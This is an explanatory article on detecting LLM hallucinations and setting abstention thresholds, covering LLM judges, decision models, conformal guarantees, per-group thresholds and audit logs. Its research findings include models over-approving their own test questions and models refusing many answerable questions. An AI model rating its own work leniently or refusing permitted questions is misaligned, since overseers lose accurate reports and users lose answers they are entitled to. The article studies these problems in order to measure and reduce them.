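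Semantic entropy did barely better than chance in this test. When a question has no answer, a model may well invent the same one every time, and the agreement among samples can then be mistaken for knowledge. The test didn't cover ordinary questions, so semantic entropy may still help find wrong answers to those. All the models were small, and the top-ranked method was the one the paper proposes.

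### A second model as judge

A product can give another language model the question, the draft and any source, and ask it whether the draft contains an error. This judge can follow a chain of reasoning and explain its verdict, which a simple entailment score can't do, but it costs more. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), judging 1,000 answers with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost about $2 to $4 and took 1.6 to 2.6 seconds per answer.

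Without a source, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. Two models trained on much the same text can learn the same falsehood, and the judge then approves the error. A model may also approve too much of its own work. When Muhamed and colleagues had models write and check test questions, the models approved 91% of their own questions on average but 82% of those by other models. Claude 4 Sonnet approved a smaller share of its own questions than of other models' questions, so the bias doesn't always favor a model's own work.

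### Decision models

On 15 September 2026, the company TypeSafe released a model named Jev in early access, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Jev was the first of what developers now call decision models. By October, a community index listed more than 170 of them, as Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?*

A decision model receives a text, a question and a list of possible answers. It returns a probability for each answer in a single pass, without generating text. For a hallucination check, the text can contain the evidence and the claim, and the possible answers can be "supported", "contradicted" and "unknown", as in a sample request in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026).

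The model first computes a number *z* for each option. It then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) / Σₗ exp(*z*ₗ/*T*)

The constant *T* controls how far the probabilities spread, and developers adjust it to improve calibration.

Jev also returns a "confidence", which is the highest probability on a different scale. Brom and Weigang give the formula as (*kp* − 1)/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options and *p* the highest probability. With three options and a highest probability of 0.8, the confidence is 0.7. An operator who mistakenly applies a threshold of 0.8 meant for the probability to the confidence will withhold too many answers. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven open decision models and found that their confidence is also a rescaled highest probability.

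A fixed list of options can also hide an error when the right option isn't on it, because the listed options still receive all the probability. Adding "none of these" lets the model reject the other options, but models often pick a wrong one instead, as Demir found with court rulings.

### Judges compared on the same answers

Liu and colleagues tested five decision models against GPT-6 Sol on 9,852 items from six datasets. The table shows balanced accuracy for Jev, for Perplexity's decision model and for GPT-6 Sol.

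| Type of error | Jev | Perplexity | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Invents facts | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Lacks support in the source | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Contradicts itself | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| Breaks the user's instructions | 62% | 71% | 79% |

The five decision models cost between 0.5% and 10% as much as GPT-6 Sol and answered in 0.22 to 0.62 seconds. When checking answers against documents, Jev and Perplexity's model matched GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy, but the other three reached only 64% to 76%. All five were worse than GPT-6 Sol at detecting contradictions within a text and broken instructions.

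Judges with equal balanced accuracy can make very different errors. On unsupported claims, Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of hallucinations and flagged 3.2% of sound answers, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and flagged 28.8%. The next table applies the three judges' error rates to the example of 1,000 drafts, counting the 150 wrong drafts as unsupported and the 850 right ones as sound.

| Judge | Missed hallucinations | False refusals | Coverage | Selective risk |
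|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 47 | 27 | 87% | 5.4% |
| Jev | 31 | 122 | 76% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 245 | 61% | 1.5% |

GPT-6 Sol would suit a product in which a wrong answer does great harm, and Perplexity's model would suit one in which refusals are the bigger problem. Both have a balanced accuracy of 83%, so an operator who saw only that figure could not tell them apart. These results use each judge's default cut-off of 0.5, and a different cut-off would change the balance between missed errors and unnecessary refusals.

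Liu and colleagues also measured how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The decision models' AUROC averaged between 0.67 and 0.73. GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Brom and Weigang report higher AUROCs, from 0.80 to 0.96, for Jev and the open model Laya. In their main test, which was easier to state, the models sorted short requests by purpose.

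Even a moderate signal can help decide which verdicts to escalate. In one set-up, Perplexity's model checked every answer for unsupported claims and passed its lowest-confidence verdicts to Jev. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-6 Sol, at a few percent of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Liu and colleagues chose the share of verdicts to pass on using the same answers they tested, but when they chose it on separate answers, their cascades' results fell by at most about half a point.

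### When the source is out of date

In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when part of the input is out of date. They gave Jev a log of people joining and leaving projects, followed by a one-line summary that left out one person's latest change. They asked which projects that person belonged to at the end of the log.

Jev chose the outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the questions that offered it, depending on the length of the log and the number of changes, even though the log contained the right answer. Jev's probabilities were almost no help in detecting errors caused by the outdated summary, with an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.83 for errors Jev made in reading the log without a summary. For summary errors in cases with two changes, the AUROC fell to 0.26, which means that Jev was usually more confident when it was wrong.

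On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95% of outdated summaries when it wrote out its reasoning first, while Jev rejected 70%. A product could therefore use a fast check for most answers and a slower one that reasons first where sources change often.

This helps only if the newer information is in the input. If the search returns only last year's price list, a draft with the old price can match the source and pass the check. The product then needs to check the document's date or search again.

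### Scores on new kinds of text

A score that works well in one test can work poorly in another. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Luna was the best model at spotting invented facts, with a balanced accuracy of 83%, but it reached only 64% on claims unsupported by a source. Across the decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%.

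How researchers collect errors also affects a detector's scores. On HADTest, for which GPT-4o inserted errors into good answers, Perplexity's model scored 17.9 points higher on invented facts than on contradicted ones. On FAVABench, whose errors models made on their own, it scored 1.4 points lower on invented facts. An operator who tests a gate only on inserted errors may misjudge which real errors it will catch.

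Changes in language and wording can also have large effects. Brom and Weigang used English requests to choose a threshold at which 95% of Jev's accepted decisions should be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. Ordinary typing mistakes also made results fall short of a target that was met on clean text. In *TypedBench* (2026), rewording a question about the priority of support tickets changed one model's accuracy by up to 24 points.

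Classifiers that read activations have less uniform results. Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs on two datasets it had not seen in training, HotpotQA and SelfAware. Averaged over the original ten models, its accuracy was 81% on the familiar datasets, 91% on HotpotQA and 76% on SelfAware. The higher accuracy on HotpotQA is probably due to easier questions, because the models' own choices between answering and declining were also much more accurate there.

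### How well models decline on their own

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. Its twenty datasets include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. According to Demir, it showed that training models to reason can make them worse at declining such questions. Nguyen and colleagues cite it alongside two other tests as evidence that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem.

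RefusalBench applies a similar test to answers from documents. Muhamed and colleagues took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or the source text in one of 176 ways. For example, they removed the name of a chief executive or gave two different figures for a company's revenue. Some changes were so slight that a model should still answer. The models could either answer or decline with a code for the reason, and a refusal counted as correct only if the code was right.

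With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, giving the correct refusal in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. These figures understate how well the models would work in a gate, because a refusal for the wrong reason still keeps a bad answer from the user. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

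More recent models can still miss unanswerable questions when the prompt gives no warning. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 8.6% of the medical questions where that was the correct answer, and Jev did so for 10.5%. Earlier results for GPT-4o suggest that a warning makes a large difference. Its rate rose from 3.7% to between 44% and 52% when the prompt said that some questions might have no answer.

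Nguyen and colleagues studied the internals of ten models to find out why they answer such questions. Just before writing its first token, a model assigns every possible token a raw score called a logit. The researchers defined the commit-abstain margin as the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest among tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Don't know". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or refused in 97.6% of cases.

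The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions (average AUROC 0.81), so the models contained information about which questions were unanswerable. However, the margin still favoured an answer for 27% of unanswerable questions.

To find the parts of the network behind this choice, the researchers attached an adjustable control to each component and looked for those that affected the margin. These made up about 5% of all components in the median model. The ones that pushed the model towards answering were mostly in earlier layers. Those that pushed it towards declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

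Strengthening the later components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Moving a threshold makes much the same trade-off. A classifier that took each component's contribution as a separate input did better, cutting refusals of answerable questions to 12.7% and raising overall accuracy by 12 points. The study didn't test wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't show whether the same components respond to a false belief.

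A decision model's confidence can also stay high when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer. Demir reports that Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink found this when they audited Jev in *Beyond Answer Confidence* (2026). A gate that relies on that confidence could then pass a verdict that no evidence supports.

Yang and colleagues gave Jev the option of handing a question to a stronger model and told it to do so when unsure, but this did little. Jev handed off 1.6% of 738 real tasks, including only 3 of the 40 it would otherwise have got wrong. For nearly all the models they tested, using a threshold on the highest probability to hand off the same share of questions made the remaining answers more accurate.

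## Setting the threshold: costs, guarantees and unequal groups

A score ranks drafts, but the operator still has to decide how low a score is too low.

### Weighing a wrong answer against a false refusal

Suppose a false refusal costs 1 unit and a wrong answer costs *k* units. If a draft has probability *p* of being right, delivering it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *k*, because it does harm only if it is wrong. Withholding it has an expected cost of *p*, because the user loses something only if the draft was right. Delivering is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *k* is less than *p*, which means

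*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

The cut-off is 0.5 for *k* = 1 and about 0.91 for *k* = 10. The grading rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks has the same form, and its penalty of nine points at *t* = 0.9 corresponds to *k* = 9. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) traces abstention under uncertainty to a 1957 paper by Chow, and the first optimal rules for it to 1970.

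This rule assigns no cost to refusing a wrong draft, but a user who gets no answer may have to look elsewhere even if the draft was wrong. If every refusal costs 1 unit, delivering the draft has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 1 − 1/*k*. The two thresholds differ mainly when *k* is small.

| Cost of a wrong answer (*k*) | Cut-off if only false refusals cost | Cut-off if every refusal costs |
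|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 (deliver everything) |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the example of 1,000 answers, the gate stopped 120 wrong drafts and withheld 80 right ones. It saved 120*k* units and lost 80, so it has a net benefit if *k* is above 80/120, or 0.67. If each of the 200 refusals loses one unit, *k* has to be above 200/120, or 1.67.

These break-even points compare the gate with no gate, so they don't show that its threshold is the best one. Of the withheld drafts, 40% were right, but the share was probably higher among those just below the threshold. If 70% of the drafts just below it were right, an operator with *k* = 1 should lower the threshold and deliver them.

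The same sum can help an operator choose a checker. For the three judges compared earlier on 1,000 drafts, Perplexity's decision model has the lowest total cost when *k* is below about 5.7, and GPT-6 Sol has the lowest above that. Jev's total cost is never clearly the lowest.

The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability. Suppose *k* is 10 and only 70% of the drafts that score 0.95 are right. Delivering each of these drafts, as the rule requires, has an expected loss of 3 units, while withholding it has an expected loss of 0.7. An operator with uncalibrated scores can instead add up the losses at each possible threshold on the calibration set and pick the threshold with the lowest total.

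### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows the coverage and selective risk at each possible threshold on a score. To draw one, the operator sorts the calibration drafts from highest to lowest score, delivers them one by one, and after each plots selective risk on the vertical axis against coverage on the horizontal.

In the example of 1,000 answers, the curve rises from 3.75% risk at 80% coverage to 15% risk at 100%. Random scores would give a roughly flat line, and a perfect score would keep the risk at zero up to 85% coverage. A curve can also start high and then fall if the model's most confident drafts include errors it has learned well.

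Selective risk is an average over all delivered answers, so a limit on it can allow drafts that the cost rule would withhold. Suppose a gate delivers 700 drafts of which 99% are right, and another 100 of which only 30% are right. It delivers 77 wrong answers in 800, a selective risk of 9.6%, which meets a limit of 10%. But 70 of the answers in the smaller group are wrong, and an operator with *k* = 10, or even *k* = 1, should withhold that group.

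### Certifying a threshold on a calibration set

A threshold that did well on a calibration set may have done so by luck. Suppose a gate delivered 300 calibration answers and none was wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make it less likely. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/*m* when there are no errors in *m* answers.

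The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to samples with errors. It is the error rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing this few errors or fewer. With three errors in 300 answers, the observed rate is 1% and the bound is about 2.6%. With 30 errors in 800 delivered answers, as in the running example, the bound is just over 5%.

The next table shows how many delivered answers an operator needs to certify a limit with 95% confidence.

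| Limit on the error rate | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with three errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 773 |

Withheld drafts don't count towards these totals, so at 40% coverage an operator needs about 750 calibration questions to get 299 delivered answers. Someone also has to establish the right answer to each question.

The bound holds for a threshold that the operator fixed in advance. If the operator tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, each of the 20 has a chance to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by the number of thresholds, so each of the 20 has to pass at 99.75% confidence. With no errors in 300 answers, the operator can then certify only that the error rate is below about 2%.

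An operator can avoid this penalty by choosing the threshold on one half of the calibration set and certifying it on the other. The operator can also test thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to permissive, and stop at the first failure, which allows each test to use the full 5%.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods set a threshold without assuming a particular distribution of scores or errors. They do assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the next user's question come from the same source, so any order of them is equally likely. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended these methods to any bounded loss that never rises as a system becomes more cautious.

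For a gate, the loss can be 1 when the user gets a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including after a refusal. The operator then sets the threshold in four steps:

1. Choose a limit *α* on the expected loss.
2. Record the score of each of the *n* calibration drafts, and whether the draft is wrong.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong drafts that would get through. Call this number *w*.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than *α*, for that threshold and every stricter one.

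With 1,000 calibration questions, a limit of 5% allows 49 wrong answers through, and a limit of 1% allows nine.

The extra 1 stands for the next user's question, whose result the operator can't yet see, so the method assumes that the answer will be wrong. By exchangeability, the next question is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 questions, so if the average loss over all of them is at most *α*, the expected loss on the next one is too. Assuming a wrong answer can only make the threshold stricter than necessary, and a stricter threshold can't increase this loss. Under mild conditions, the expected loss is at most 2/(*n* + 1) below *α*, or 0.2 percentage points with 1,000 questions.

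The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue that a model missed in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must often have exceeded 10% on individual splits. An operator has only one calibration set and may prefer the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives 95% confidence in the chosen threshold but usually lowers coverage somewhat.

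### Marginal and selective risk

The procedure above counts a refusal as zero loss, so it limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) calls this the marginal deployment risk and distinguishes it from the selective deployment risk, the average risk among delivered answers. When answers are either right or wrong, marginal risk roughly equals coverage times selective risk.

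In the example of 1,000 answers, the marginal risk is 3% and the selective risk is 3.75%. But if a gate delivers only 50 of the 1,000 answers and half of those are wrong, its marginal risk is 2.5%, which meets a limit of 5%, while its selective risk is 50%. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal measure for an operator that must keep total harm under a fixed limit, and the selective measure when only low-risk cases should go out. A user deciding whether to trust an answer also needs the selective measure.

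Selective risk is harder to guarantee because it can rise as the threshold rises. If a gate delivers ten answers and one is wrong, the risk is 10%. If a stricter threshold then removes five of the right answers, the risk rises to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise with the threshold, their procedure can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proposes a correction based on stability: the operator estimates how much the risk changes when one question is added to or removed from the calibration set, and subtracts that amount from the limit. In a test with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among the labels delivered, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points, and applying it raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above. Learn-then-Test, an older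 method whose guarantee holds with a stated confidence, withheld more labels and varied more between trials. The correction is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos has not proved that the estimate is always large enough.

Bai and Jin instead compute an "e-value" for each draft. A high e-value is evidence of low risk, and the method ensures that the e-value multiplied by the draft's true risk averages at most 1. In a batch of *m* drafts, the product delivers the largest group of *j* drafts whose e-values all reach *m*/(*αj*). With ten drafts and a limit *α* of 10%, delivering all ten requires e-values of at least 10, and delivering only one requires at least 100.

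They tested this on machine-written reports of chest X-rays, with 100 reports for calibration and 200 to choose from. Their measure of risk was a weighted count of missed and invented findings, so a report could count as partly wrong. Averaged over 100 runs, the risk stayed within its limits. The method suits batches of reports better than a chatbot, because for a single question the selective guarantee is the same as the marginal one.

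### Deleting doubtful claims from a long answer

Withholding a long answer because of one false sentence also loses the true ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a conformal method that deletes doubtful claims and keeps the rest.

GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it. For every calibration question, the researchers find the lowest score threshold at and above which filtering leaves only true claims. They sort these thresholds in ascending order and use the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 25 calibration questions (*n*) and a 20% limit on the probability that a false claim remains (*α*), that is the 21st. For a new question from the same source, the probability that every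 remaining claim is true is then at least 80%.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on three kinds of questions, 50 of each, and checked the claims by hand. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method removed about half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share of answers without a false claim rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by about as much, and the method removed only about 10% of the claims.

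One draft about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy included a date of birth and three nominations for a literary prize. The filter removed these details and kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. Another draft listed four people called John Estes, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist, so a user who wanted one of the others would get accurate information about the wrong person.

An answer with no claims left counts as factual, because it contains nothing false. Suppose the filter empties 40 of 100 answers, and 48 of the other 60 are entirely true. Factuality is then 88%, but only 80% of the non-empty answers are free of errors. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the second figure along with the share of answers that aren't empty. They also measure how often a filtered answer still contains enough to answer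 the question.

The researchers tested the method on answers based on documents, using open models and assuming that the search had always found the right source. When they required high factuality, many answers became empty or useless. The guarantee also failed when the test questions differed from the calibration questions, and when the researchers added distracting material. Operators can reduce computation by using small entailment models to score claims, since these matched or beat language models with less than a hundredth of the computation.

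Filtering a chain of reasoning can also remove a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method so that the remaining claims are coherent as well as factual.

### What a guarantee does not cover

All these guarantees apply to questions like those in the calibration set, answered by the same system, and they can lapse after launch when either changes, even if only the prompt is different. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from school exams, with a 10% limit on selective risk. When they changed the prompt to ask Qwen3-4B for step-by-step reasoning but kept the old threshold, selective risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating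 brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

A guarantee also depends on correct labels in the calibration set. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and at 10% it fell to 8.5%. Most of the answers had been right, so the flips mainly marked right answers as wrong, which raised the threshold. A grader who shares the model's mistaken beliefs would instead mark wrong answers as right, and the threshold would end up too low.

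A limit on errors also does not guarantee any coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were wrong on more than 56% of questions. No useful threshold could meet the 10% limit, so both models answered no questions.

A limit on the average error rate does not protect every user. Suppose 80% of delivered answers go to people with easy questions and 2% of those answers are wrong, while 20% go to people with hard questions and 30% of those are wrong. Overall selective risk is 7.6%, so the gate meets a 10% limit despite the high error rate on hard questions.

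### When one threshold widens the gap between groups

Raising a single threshold doesn't always fix this. Jones and colleagues studied models that classify photographs, X-rays and texts, using five datasets from which such models were known to learn misleading shortcuts. For example, many patients with fluid around a lung have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including some who haven't been diagnosed or treated yet.

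On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only 50% of the examples. The next-lowest group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the model judged hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

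Accuracy can fall in this way when the model makes many confident errors on a group's questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from one group and gets 60 right. If 20 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones score above the confidence threshold, only those 50 are delivered, and the group's accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, which requires knowing each example's group, abstention helped all the groups. The experiments used image and text classifiers that predate today's chatbots, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to them. The problem can still arise with any score that is high for one group's errors.

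### Separate thresholds for each group

Salem and colleagues tested whether separate thresholds protect groups better. Their method can group questions by subject and by difficulty, but the version of ARC Challenge they used has only one subject, so its groups differed only in difficulty. They used the model's own confidence to classify questions as easy, medium or hard.

The method sets five thresholds: one for all questions, one for the subject and one for each of the three levels of difficulty. With the Bonferroni correction, each threshold has to pass at 99% confidence. The method sets the difficulty thresholds first, then the two broader ones using the questions that remain unanswered. The product delivers a draft if the draft passes any threshold that applies to it.

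The table compares this method with a single threshold set at 95% confidence. Each of the 500 trials used half of the questions for calibration and half for testing.

| Model | Thresholds | Coverage | Selective risk | Trials over the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | By group | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | By group | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
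| Gemma-3-4B | One | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | By group | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The 11% for Qwen3-4B refers to the error rate over all delivered answers, so it doesn't show that any particular group was worse off. Salem and colleagues attribute the 11% to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Their procedure also tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, without correcting for the number tried, which probably contributed. Chance probably contributed too, because each trial measured the error rate on only about 500 delivered answers in the test half.

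With a single threshold, the error rate of the worst-off difficulty group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix of questions. When half of the test questions were hard, compared with a third in calibration, even Qwen3-4B's overall error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels reduced that share to zero.

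Defining difficulty by the model's own confidence could have exaggerated this effect, because a shift towards hard questions is then a shift towards low scores. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test using another model's confidence to measure difficulty. A single threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. When the researchers tightened the single threshold until it answered the same share of questions as the group method, it protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons. The exception was Gemma-3-4B with extra hard questions, where that group's error rate exceeded the limit in 8.6% of trials with one threshold and 5.4% with several. The group method still has a practical advantage because it finds a safe level of strictness by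 itself, whereas the researchers had to take the single threshold's level from the group method's results.

Switching Qwen3-4B from a single threshold to a separate one for each group prevents about 51 wrong answers per 1,000 questions but withholds about 320 more right ones. Under the cost rule, the switch is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about six times as harmful as a false refusal.

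Finer groups also need much more calibration data. An operator with 57 subjects and three levels of difficulty has 171 groups. To certify a 10% limit for all of them at once with the Bonferroni correction, each group needs at least 78 delivered calibration answers with no errors, or more than 13,000 in total. The method of Salem and colleagues applies a broader threshold to groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions, so the smallest groups lose their separate protection.

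Applying the same error limit to every group can also leave some groups with fewer answers. If a model is less accurate for one group, such as people who ask in a language it handles poorly, that group needs a stricter threshold and gets more refusals. A system that refuses every question from a group still meets the error limit for that group, so Salem and colleagues advise operators to track coverage for each group as well as errors.

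## What an operator must record and sample to audit a gate

The guarantee on a certified threshold holds only for questions like those in the calibration set, so an operator also has to measure the gate's errors on real questions. The number of users who complained and the number of answers the gate withheld are easy to get after launch, but neither measures how often the gate was wrong.

### Why complaints and refusal counts are not enough

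People complain about errors they notice, and plausible errors are hard to notice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had a doctor review 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. Five were wrong, all by a small margin. Two put the threshold for a type of rapid heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, a difference few patients would spot. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more fluent and plausible.

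Experience with a product does little to help users judge it if they never learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant and then answered again. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, assistants with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for assistants with a perfect record and 48% for those that had always been wrong. Unlike most chatbots, these assistants had instructions to argue for a particular answer.

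Ratings come from a small, unrepresentative group of users. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) reports 2,433 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for 30,200 questions to a tool that summarises research, and 85% of the ratings were positive. In other products, angry users leave most of the ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployment where ratings implied that 34% of answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. In their own simulations, the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only with rough prior knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings.

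Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, so a gate that replaces hallucinations with refusals could lower its product's satisfaction ratings even if every refusal was justified.

The count of withheld answers can also mislead, because users can't report that a draft they never saw was right. When Masimov and colleagues audited 606 claims that their checker had flagged as contradicting the guidelines, only 284 (47%) were hallucinations, and another 235 agreed with the guidelines. Counting every flag as a caught hallucination would have roughly doubled the gate's apparent success.

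Complaints are still useful for repairs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that models fixed specific faults more often when they had the user's feedback. But confirmed complaints give only a minimum error rate. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service system in production, treats its rate of confirmed failures as a minimum.

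### What each record should hold

To audit a gate, an operator needs a record of each decision, including the draft that the user didn't see.

| Field | What an auditor can test with it |
|---|---|
| Question, its time and any earlier messages it depends on | Whether the draft answered the question, and which topics or languages have more errors |
| Retrieved passages and the version of each document | Whether the source supported the draft at the time |
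| Draft | Whether a withheld answer was right, and whether a correction added an error |
| Each score, or "no score" | How well the score separates right drafts from wrong ones, and how often the checker failed |
| Threshold in force | Whether the gate followed its rule, and what a different threshold would have done |
| Action and reason | Coverage, with abstentions and policy refusals counted separately |
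| Message shown | Whether the user received the draft, a changed answer, a warning or a refusal |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the gate | Whether errors increased after an update |
| Later corrections and complaints | Which errors the checker missed |

The operator has to save each draft and its score as the system produces them, because asking the question again may produce a different draft and score. Masimov and colleagues ran their whole system three times on the same 160 questions. Only about 12% of the hallucinations caught in at least one run were caught in all three.

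When a product corrects answers, the operator needs to record both the draft and the final message. Masimov and colleagues' checker was still flagging 49 real errors when the correction process ended, and the corrections had introduced 17 of them. The operator also needs to record document versions, because 37 of the 606 flagged claims followed a different version of a guideline from the one in the system.

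Saved passages help an auditor find the cause of a failure. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes an assistant for supercomputer users, tests separately whether the search returned the needed passage and whether the document collection contained it. The operator can then improve the search if it missed an available passage, or add a document if the collection lacked the passage. Passages also help automatic judges detect errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges had F1 scores between 0.19 and 0.22 without the source and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

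*Operating Against Hallucination in Production*, by the consultant Nakrani, includes a database design for such a log. The design records the document version, the model version, the action and a verdict for each claim. It has no field for the threshold, the gate's version or the message shown, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a rise in refusals came from a stricter threshold or from worse drafts.

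### Keeping records of private questions

These records can contain a person's symptoms, debts or criminal charges. Keeping all of them puts users at unnecessary risk, because audit reviewers will read only a small sample.

An operator can keep the score, threshold, action and version numbers for every question, but the full text for only a random 1%. Out of one million questions, that leaves about 10,000 full records, far more than most operators can pay experts to label. The software should make the random choice when it writes the record, before anyone knows whether the user will complain. But the operator can't investigate a complaint about an answer whose text it has deleted. Keeping all text for a few days before deleting most of it would help with complaints that arrive in that time. Where the law requires logs, the operator has less freedom to delete them.

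Removing names protects users only partly, since a rare illness and a small town may be enough to identify someone. Removing more detail can make the labels worse, because a reviewer who can't see the patient's age may be unable to judge a dose. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed about an answer. For health and legal questions, it may be safer to leave the text intact and let only staff of the hospital or law firm read it.

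The same concern applies to automatic judges. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, 2026) trained PrecepTron, a judge that runs on a single graphics processor inside a hospital, so patient data doesn't have to leave. They used doctors' scores from only 2 to 46 cases per task. On three of five tasks, PrecepTron agreed with doctors at least as often as doctors agreed with each other.

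If users can opt out of storage, the operator should report how many do. People with the most sensitive questions may opt out most often, and the audit would then provide little evidence about those questions.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the gate only logs what it would have done. The operator can then estimate the gate's false refusals by labeling a sample of the drafts it would have withheld.

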